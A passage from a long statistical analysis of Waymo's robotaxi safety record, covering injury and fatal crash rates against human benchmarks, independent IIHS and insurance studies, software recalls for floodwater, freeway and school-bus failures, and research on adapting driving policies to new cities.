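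The change in the overall rate could be due to chance. The fall in injury crashes is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be anywhere from 12% to 89%, and the injury count omits seven crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. These rates also can't be combined with Waymo's, because the IIHS researchers generally did not count a crash in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

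### What are the remaining crashes?

Waymo's published chart of injury crashes by type leaves out 16 of the 183. These are probably head-on crashes, since the matching chart for airbags includes that type. The table includes the 16 by subtracting the charted crashes from the total.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo to June 2026 | Of which since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
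| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 44 |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | 15 |
| Head-on (by subtraction) | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 7 |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 4 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 3 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 3 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 20 | 3 | 0 |

The biggest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. Intersection crashes also showed the largest reduction in Waymo's first 56.7 million miles (Kusano et al., 2025).

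Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and its rate for them is only 48% lower than that of human drivers. A typical rear-end crash involves one vehicle hitting another from behind, so a car that never hit the vehicle in front but was hit from behind as often as a human driver would have a rate about 50% lower. Waymo's figure would therefore fit cars that almost never hit others from behind but are still hit at the human rate.

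Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes and is consistent with no difference.

Understanding AI's Kai Williams read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag:

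| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| The Waymo wasn't hit | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In half of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The unclear cases included the teenager whose foot a Waymo ran over in Arizona, a cyclist who rode into a Waymo that had stopped in a crosswalk, and a driver who hit a Waymo after it braked for a dog. In another unclear case, a Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. That was the only one of the 78 crashes in which a moving Waymo ran into someone or something and could plausibly share the blame.

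Waymo wrote the reports, so they may obscure some of its mistakes. Jang shows how much a company's wording can matter. The study used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on crash reports from all the companies that file them with NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

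Jang therefore used the points of contact instead. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang also found that crashes with no other vehicle made up a much smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. So did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, though that result is less certain because it depends on how the model sorted the crashes. These shares don't measure how often automated cars crash, but they are consistent with the pattern in Waymo's crash rates.

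### Why other drivers' mistakes hide the trend

A crash rate is the sum of crashes to which Waymo's driving contributes and crashes it could hardly have prevented:

total rate = rate from Waymo's mistakes + rate from other people's mistakes

Better software can reduce the first part to zero, but it has much less effect on the second. Suppose Waymo contributed to six of the 78 crashes, counting the four unclear ones and the two in which it wasn't hit. If it halved its own mistakes, the total would fall by about 4%. Detecting a change that small would take around 5,000 crashes in each period, or more than 7 billion miles at the current injury rate. The total would therefore look the same for years whether Waymo made great progress on its own errors or none.

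Separating crashes by type is a rough way around this. Other people's mistakes probably cause most front-to-rear, secondary and head-on crashes. The combined rate for these types was 0.46 per million miles before September 2025 and has been 0.48 since. The combined rate for all other types fell by half, from 0.28 to 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 72% for the drop. The human benchmark for those same types fell by only about 13%.

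This is the best evidence in Waymo's figures that its own driving has continued to improve, but it depends on grouping the crash types after the counts were known. If only front-to-rear crashes are excluded, the rate of the remaining crashes falls by about 21%, which could be chance. Crash type is also a poor guide to fault. Human drivers who run red lights cause some of the intersection crashes, and a Waymo that brakes for no reason can cause someone to hit it from behind.

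The estimated weight of the tail depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In the power-law model, total failures grow as mileage to the power *a*. Waymo's mileage grew 2.13-fold between September 2025 and June 2026, and its injury crashes grew 1.95-fold, which puts *a* near 0.9, a very heavy tail. For the group whose rate fell by half, *a* is about 0.6, though the uncertainty from chance alone runs from 0.4 to 0.9. For front-to-rear, secondary and head-on crashes, *a* is slightly above 1, which means no improvement. An estimate from all crashes therefore makes the tail look heavier than it may be, because it counts other drivers' mistakes as Waymo's failures.

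Waymo should be able to prevent some rear-end crashes, even those where the other driver is legally to blame, by choosing better places to stop and braking less suddenly. Understanding AI found crashes in which a Waymo had stopped in a no-stopping zone, or for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

The crash types are also too broad to show whether new kinds of failure are running out. Suppose Waymo's cars had 100 unknown faults, each causing an injury crash once per billion miles. Together they would have caused about 27 crashes by June 2026, nearly all from different faults. In Waymo's table, those crashes would look the same as 27 crashes caused by one fault.

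### Independent checks

IIHS's overall result supports Waymo's. Over 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to classify each crash, and they counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. They did not correct for crashes that people fail to report or adjust for which streets Waymo used.

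The city results are less consistent. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and, according to IIHS's release, 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

San Francisco deserves more attention because Waymo had 25 police-reportable crashes there. Waymo probably drove on harder streets than the human drivers did, since its cars stayed mostly in the city itself and the human figures cover a wider area that includes Oakland. California police records also miss many crashes that only damage property, according to Waymo's release notes. The IIHS data fit this, since 53% of the human crashes recorded around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury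 crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75% below the human rate. The 35% figure therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage, but an independent check does not reproduce the 90% in Waymo's own table.

Part of Waymo's injury advantage comes from empty cars. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 driverless crashes that IIHS considered police-reportable. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury. Airbag crashes are also 82% below Waymo's benchmark, and empty cars don't affect that figure because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

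Insurance liability claims come closer to measuring Waymo's own mistakes, because the person making the claim has to hold Waymo responsible. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's claims over 3.8 million miles with those of human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features.

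Between the two studies, Waymo's property claims fell from 24% of the human rate to 12%. This is consistent with its own mistakes falling faster than its crashes, though two estimates are weak evidence of a trend. Injury claims appeared to rise from none to 8% of the human rate, probably only because 3.8 million miles was too short a distance to expect many. Waymo employees helped with this research, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

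### Deaths and serious injuries

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the probability of driving m miles with no deaths is exp(−1.09m ÷ 100 million). This drops below 5% at about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

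Waymo's 271.3 million miles would almost be enough if no one had died. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot, according to Understanding AI. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died. One death raises the test's requirement by 160 million miles, to about 435 million. The test counts deaths regardless of who caused them, so this one counts even though Waymo may have been unable to prevent the crash.

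The national death rate is also a poor match for city streets. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo was in one, human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of doing as well; if it was in two, about 6%. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable comparison.

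Waymo has also simulated how its system would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation gives results without waiting for more miles, but these tests cover only crashes that people have had, and a self-driving car may crash in other ways.

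Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths through September 2025, and still three through June 2026. At the earlier rate, the 144 million miles in between would have produced about 3.4 more, with about a 3% chance of none. The rate may not have fallen as much as this suggests, because some of the newest serious crashes may be missing. Waymo counts these crashes only after it obtains a police report, and marks the rest as unknown.

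## Do new cities, weather and road types bring new kinds of failure?

Waymo's injury crash rate has probably fallen a little in the cities where it has driven longest. Both hypotheses predict this, and their predictions differ only when the cars start driving in new places or conditions. Between late 2025 and November 2026, Waymo opened in several new cities, encountered worse storms and took its cars onto freeways. The freeways clearly brought a new kind of failure and the storms probably did too, but it is hard to attribute any new kind of failure to a new city alone.

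### New cities

Waymo's injury crashes have not clustered in the months after a launch, as we would expect if each new city brought new kinds of failure. Up to September 2025, Austin's rate was lower than San Francisco's or Los Angeles's, and Atlanta's was only somewhat above the fleet's average. But Atlanta had just seven crashes, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.7 per million miles, and a rate twice the average would be easy to miss.

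A count that includes minor crashes seems to show the opposite, but Austin's high rate in it may come from underestimated mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Austin 10.15 reported crashes per million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, compared with about 7 for San Francisco and Los Angeles and 2.90 for Phoenix. The study estimated each city's mileage by dividing Waymo's recent miles according to each city's share of all miles to December 2025, which gives too few to a city where the service is growing quickly. Austin's share came to 7.3 million miles. Waymo's later totals suggest roughly 13 million, which would bring Austin's rate down to between 5 and 6, no worse than San Francisco's.

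Reports of odd behaviour cluster in the newer cities. *Wacky Waymo Adventures* (Reynolds, 2026) lists nine mishaps from the first five months of 2026, eight of them in Texas or Atlanta. One car drove the wrong way through a school zone in the San Antonio area, another turned left against a red light in Dallas, and dozens of empty cars circled the same Atlanta neighbourhood because of a routing problem. Austin and Atlanta account for only 11% of the miles in Waymo's published crash figures, but nobody outside Waymo knows how far its cars have driven in Dallas or San Antonio. Reynolds picked the incidents for their comic value, and local news is more likely to cover a robotaxi's mistake where robotaxis are new.

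Even when failures do cluster after a launch in a new city, something else may have caused them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a television station in Atlanta aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. Officials in Texas soon counted at least 19 similar violations, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo had only recently arrived in both places. But in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the failure to a software release that it had sent to its whole fleet that month.

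New kinds of failure also turn up in cities where the cars already operate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo mispredicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Because the cars run the same software, one can repeat another's error before anyone has time to fix it.

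Five months later, also in Phoenix, a Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for the crash to happen. The pole stood within the road with no hard edge marked on the map, the software rated the likely damage from hitting it as low, it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. By then, Waymo had been carrying the public without a driver in Phoenix for more than three years.

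In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and led to gridlock. Actuarial Review attributes the gridlock to self-driving software that could not handle so much unfamiliar information at once, including extra pedestrians in the road and other robotaxis that could not determine what to do either.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. The flood swept the car away but hurt nobody, according to The Washington Times (2026).

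Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 of its driverless cars because, on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that might be too flooded to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The filing doesn't give the cause of the defect. The software may have been balancing the danger of the water against the danger of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road.

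The car detected that something was wrong, but slowing down was the wrong precaution. A lower speed gives a car more time to deal with most strange things in the road, but it doesn't keep deep water from floating the car.

The case fits the expansion hypothesis well. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo's cars had driven roughly 230 million rider-only miles with the weakness before it caused a known incident. San Antonio was still on Waymo's list of future cities in December 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The failure appeared there within about five months. If San Antonio had accounted for 1% of the miles by April, a failure equally likely on every mile would have had a 1% chance of appearing there first. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because Waymo had entered several cities by then and a flood-related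 failure in any of them would have seemed equally strong evidence.

San Antonio, the storm and the faster road all contributed, but it's impossible to tell from one incident which mattered most. The failure could have happened in a city where the cars had been driving for longer, if it had rained enough.

On the day of the incident, Waymo shrank its operating domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. While cars avoid likely floods, a lack of new incidents is weak evidence that they can handle flooded roads.

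### Snow and ice

Much less is known about winter driving. None of the five areas for which Waymo publishes crash rates gets regular snow, so its 271.3 million rider-only miles contain almost no evidence about it. That may change, since Waymo's expansion plans in late 2025 included Detroit. Waymo's fleet has hardly driven in snow or ice, so the lack of recalls concerning them doesn't show that its software can handle them.

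Snow changes several parts of the task at once. It covers lane markings and kerbs, and falling flakes reflect the lidar's laser light. Ice makes it harder to stop. A car's braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. A typical value of μ is about 0.7 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. At 30 mph, braking takes about 13 metres on the dry road and about 92 metres on the ice. A car that relies on braking when it is unsure therefore needs to become unsure much earlier in winter.

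The pricing study predicts crash rates for Miami, Boston and Denver, three cities outside its data. Confidence is highest for Denver because its streets and pedestrian numbers resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. However, the study's weather data cover rain and fog but not snow, so the prediction doesn't account for the most obvious difference between Denver and Phoenix.

### Freeways and the edge of the permitted area

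Freeways have no crossings or traffic lights and very few pedestrians, so they lack many of the situations that make city driving hard. But crashes on them can do more harm, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph.

Waymo's freeway driving is the clearest case of a new road type bringing a new kind of failure. Waymo was still testing on freeways in October 2025. By June 2026 it had decided on a recall because its cars were entering freeway construction zones, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The incidents in that filing happened in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo had already driven for years on other roads.

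In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after more such incidents, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo doesn't publish its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often its cars made these mistakes.

Freeways also have their own customs, such as the rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that someone can clear debris ahead. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a Waymo that tried to overtake one and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by the same manoeuvre after moving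 to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car. A driver who had never heard of a rolling roadblock could still work out that passing a swerving police car was a bad idea. If self-driving systems could do the same, expansion would bring far fewer unexpected failures.

Restricting cars to a permitted area creates a different problem. The Waymo that strayed onto US 101 in October 2025 stopped because it wasn't cleared for freeways. It was just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, with no shoulder to pull onto. According to Understanding AI, four vehicles got round it over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, before the crash that sent a pickup truck off the freeway.

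In early March 2026, construction forced a Waymo in Miami to the edge of its service area. According to a passenger's post on Reddit, the car braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until it was towed, and several drivers swerved to avoid it. Waymo admitted the event fell short of its standards.

In both cases the car followed a rule against driving any further, and stopping there created the danger. An on-ramp, or a freeway without a shoulder, may have nowhere safe to stop.

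Expanding a self-driving car's service area doesn't always mean it will reach the limits of where it can drive less often. Doubling each side of a square area doubles its outer boundary but quadruples the space inside, so a car should reach that boundary less often per mile. But if the car isn't allowed on freeways, every on-ramp inside the area is also a limit. Waymo restored all of those limits when it stopped using freeways in November 2026. Its flood restrictions add others that change with the weather. Hogan raises the related problem that police may direct a robotaxi onto a detour that leads to a highway it isn't allowed to use.

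### Counting Waymo's recalls

Waymo decided on or filed eight software recalls between January 2024 and November 2026:

| Date | Kind of failure | Vehicles | Reported harm | Rider-only miles so far (millions) | Tied to a new operating domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Misjudging a vehicle under tow at an angle | 444 | 2 collisions, no injuries | 12 | No |
| 5 June 2024 | Hitting a pole within the road | 672 | 1 collision, no injuries | 20 | No |
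| 1 May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | 75 | No |
| 2 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions or injuries | 155 | No |
| 24 April 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 car swept away, no injuries | 235 | Yes, weather and a new city |
| 8 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None reported | 260 | Yes, freeways |
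| 19 November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries | 350 | Yes, freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Mishandling traffic that police direct by hand | 4,488 | 1 collision, no injuries reported | 350 | No |

The dates are when Waymo decided on each recall, except for November 2026, which is the filing date. The mileages are estimates interpolated between published totals, and the last one assumes the fleet kept up its spring 2026 pace.

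Most of Waymo's recalls cover nearly every driverless car it had at the time, so the number of vehicles is a poor measure of how serious a recall is. The rise from 444 to 4,488 mainly reflects the fleet's growth. The kinds of failure have also changed. The first three recalls involved 19 collisions with objects that the cars had misjudged or failed to avoid. Most of the later recalls involve cars that entered places they should have avoided or moved when they should have waited, with only one reported collision among them.

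Closed freeway lanes are close enough to freeway construction zones to treat as the same kind of failure. That leaves seven kinds:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider-only miles (millions) | 40 | 120 | 180 |
| New kinds of failure | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| New kinds per 100 million miles | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| New kinds not tied to expansion | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, per 100 million miles | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

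New kinds of failure are appearing slightly more often, at an annual pace of about 3.4 in 2026, but the rate per mile is only a third of what it was in 2024 because the fleet now drives so much further. The rate per mile matters more to a passenger deciding whether to take a ride, while a city or regulator has to deal with all the failures that occur each year.

In the bottom row, new kinds of failure became rarer per mile each year, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts for a fixed domain. The flood and freeway failures offset the latest decline, so the overall rate stayed flat between 2025 and 2026, as the expansion hypothesis predicts. None of the four new kinds before 2026 was tied to a new operating domain, but two of the three in 2026 were.

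None of this is statistically conclusive. If new kinds of failure had appeared at a constant rate per mile, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that at least two of the seven fell within the miles driven in 2024.

### Comparing the count with the power law

In the power-law model, the number of kinds seen grows as mileage to the power *a*. If a kind i first appears at mileage mᵢ and the fleet has now driven M miles, the best estimate of *a* from n kinds is

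a = n / Σ ln(M / mᵢ)

The answer depends on whether a new kind of failure is dated from its first crash or from its recall. Waymo's cars had been hitting gates and chains since at least December 2022, when the fleet had driven about a million rider-only miles, but the recall came about 75 million miles into the fleet's record. The table gives estimates for both dating methods.

| | All seven kinds | Without floods and freeways |
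|---|---|---|
| Dated by the recall | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Dated by the first known incident | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Driving a hundred times as far would cut the rate of new kinds of failure by about 90% if *a* is 0.49, but by only about 68% if it is 0.75. The 0.75 estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.4. A value of 1 would mean that new kinds of failure weren't becoming rarer at all.

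Leaving out the flood and freeway failures lowers the estimate by 0.12 to 0.17. Expansion therefore makes the tail look heavier, but the size of the effect is close to a guess because the comparison is between only two kinds of failure and five others. The school-bus failure doesn't fit the model well either, because it came from a software change rather than a rare situation that cars hadn't yet encountered. Engineers can introduce new kinds of failure as well as remove old ones, even if the cars never leave Phoenix.

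### How far the count can be trusted

Regulators' attention affects what becomes a recall, and when. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo was already working on collisions with gates and chains when the agency opened an inquiry in May 2024. NHTSA cited seven collisions, and Waymo later told it about nine more. Waymo finished updating its cars in December 2024 but didn't decide on a recall until May 2025, when it did so to meet its reporting obligations. In contrast, a recall came 15 days after a single low-speed collision with a utility pole. If the same threshold had applied to both problems, the gate and chain collisions would probably have led to Waymo's first recall instead of its third.

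Some of the kinds of failure that appeared in 2026 might have gone unnoticed in 2024, because a fleet of more than 4,000 cars in many cities attracts more cameras and complaints than one of 444. NHTSA's interest in school buses started with a news report. The two cars that hit the towed pickup did little damage, and Waymo considered such an encounter exceptionally rare, but it decided on a recall after discussing the collisions with NHTSA five times in less than two months.

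The list also misses some kinds of failure altogether. It has no entry for the San Francisco blackout, the empty cars circling in Atlanta, or the stops at the edge of the permitted area. Adding these would raise the counts for 2025 and 2026, but it would make the comparison unfair to those years unless someone searched 2024 equally hard.

The trend also depends on how broadly each kind of failure is defined. Under broad definitions, the eight recalls fall into three kinds: misjudging objects, ignoring temporary instructions about where or when to drive, and entering floodwater. One new kind appeared each year, so the rate of new kinds per 100 million miles fell from 2.5 to 0.8 and then 0.6. Under narrow definitions, the freeway construction recall could count as two kinds, because some cars missed signs closing a ramp and others drove between cones. Counting the rolling roadblock separately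 as well would bring the total to five new kinds in 2026, or 2.8 per 100 million miles, which would be an increase from 2025.

The fall since 2024 survives both changes, while the trend from 2025 to 2026 depends on the definitions.

### Research on moving to a new city

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used simulation to measure how much of a system's skill carries over to a new place, which incidents alone can't show. They trained a driving policy, the part of a system that chooses its next movement, to imitate human drivers in Boston, then ran it unchanged in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenes. A policy trained on 3,200 scenes of human driving in Singapore did so in only 55%, so part of the problem was that imitation needs a lot of data.

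Their own method, NOMAD, uses no recordings of Singapore's drivers. It works in three steps:

1. Build a simulator from the new city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density.
2. Fill it with copies of the Boston policy and let them practise among one another. Each copy gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
3. Penalise the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, so that it keeps human-like habits except where the new streets make them unworkable.

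After a billion simulated interactions, which took 72 hours on one graphics processor, the success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. The table shows how the failures changed in a typical run. Some scenes appear in both of the first two rows.

| Outcome in Singapore | Boston policy unchanged | After practice on Singapore's map |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
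| Ran out of time without either | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Practising in the Boston simulator and then moving to Singapore helped much less. Wang and colleagues concluded that what the policy learned was largely specific to the city where it practised. They found similar gains from NOMAD when moving from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

These results are encouraging for common failures. Driving on the wrong side of the road causes failures in many scenes, and one round of practice mostly removes the mistake. In the earlier model's terms, practice can deal with the most frequent failures in a new city's batch before any passenger encounters them.

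The study can't show whether practice also removes rare failures. If a nine-second scene covers about 100 metres, a collision in 0.7% of scenes means one about every 9 miles. That rate is far too high for the test to measure failures that happen once in millions of miles. The simulator also leaves out perception and the finer details of how a car moves. Wang and colleagues warn that unmapped parking areas, local driving customs and rare real-world events may still cause failures. A lane map wouldn't have shown the flood in San Antonio or the police car on a Californian freeway.

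Larger models may need less local data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Wayve, a British self-driving company, in which a large model drove without local data in new cities that were similar enough to its training data. It still needed recordings of local driving in places with very different traffic patterns.

The pricing study uses 648 real Waymo crashes in four cities to examine how well crash rates in some cities predict the rate in another. Its model starts from an average crash rate and adjusts it for the roads, the weather, the software version and the city. Cities with similar streets, land use and pedestrian numbers get similar adjustments, so crash data from Austin affects the estimate for Denver more than the one for Boston.

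| City | Most similar city in the data | Central forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |

Miami's range is so wide that an insurer could hardly use it to set a price. The central forecasts also look too low, since even Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles. They seem to be based on a typical software version, but by the model's estimate, the version behind most of the crashes has about six times the typical rate. Forecasts based on that version would be roughly 4 to 7 crashes per million miles, in line with the cities where Waymo already drives.

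The study then tested the approach by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Predictions that used a single average rate for every city were very poor, which confirms that crash rates differ between cities. But taking account of which cities were similar did not improve the predictions. The model's estimate of how much cities differ, after allowing for roads, weather and software, was also almost identical to its initial assumption, because four cities were too few to change it. Simulations in the study suggest that an insurer would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing that its measure of similarity predicts crashes better than a simpler measure.

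## Do failures stay fixed once a company has corrected them?

Two of Waymo's failures continued after the company tried to correct them. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix in November 2025, and kept entering closed freeway lanes after a recall in June 2026. The school-bus failure had probably become much rarer by spring 2026. Waymo has stopped the freeway failure only by keeping its cars off freeways.

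### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a school bus loads or unloads children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign called a stop arm, and drivers must wait until it has finished. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had a report of only this incident but thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

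Waymo described the error in its recall filing with NHTSA. The software already had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction change, so the failure is a small example of the interactions between subsystems that worried Wentworth.

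Waymo's engineers identified the error in October and sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. On the first day of the rollout, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined.

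Some of those five cars may not have had the fix yet. But CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. NHTSA's defects office had already asked Waymo, in Tanya Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and on 10 December it filed one covering 3,067 vehicles.

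The recall used the November update as its remedy and brought no new software. The Austin district had documented 23 violations by 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). That is four more in roughly six school weeks, or about 0.7 a week. The fix may have halved the rate, but with so few violations the drop could be chance.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Five human drivers also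 passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered.

A car had again passed a stopped school bus, but for a different reason, so the November fix could have worked perfectly without preventing it. Whether this counts as the old failure returning depends on whether failures are grouped by what the car did or by the cause. What the car did matters more to a child crossing the road, but engineers need to know the cause to make a repair.

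### What the November 2026 query adds

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's fix for school bus violations was adequate and why incidents continued. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

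A majority of incidents could come after the fix even if the fix helped a lot. Waymo's published totals imply roughly 30 million rider-only miles between mid-September 2025 and the end of the rollout, and about 190 million in the year that followed. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, the rate per mile fell as long as less than about 86% of the incidents came after the fix. If the count stops in March 2026, the threshold is about 70%. A majority could be 51% or 95%, so the public statement isn't enough to tell whether the rate fell.

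Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March. From the end of March to early November there were about 20 school weeks, in which Austin's old rate would have produced about 30 violations. Having no violations in that time would be strong evidence of a large improvement, probably at least tenfold. Having no citations is weaker evidence, because citations depend on cameras and on officials continuing to issue them. Any improvement also can't be due entirely to the fix made the previous November, since violations continued into January.

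### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, regards the case as a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. Waymo's explanation covers cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved again, but Koopman reports that many cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed. Waymo's filing gives this some support, because it links 12 citations to the error, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. So at least seven of those violations either had another cause or had not led to a citation that Waymo linked to the error.

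Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed repairs, but the recall's remedy was the November update, so the filing supports only one. Koopman's point about experience is stronger. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles, mostly on earlier software, before one release broke an ability the cars had apparently had. Miles driven on an old version are evidence about a new version only to the extent that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

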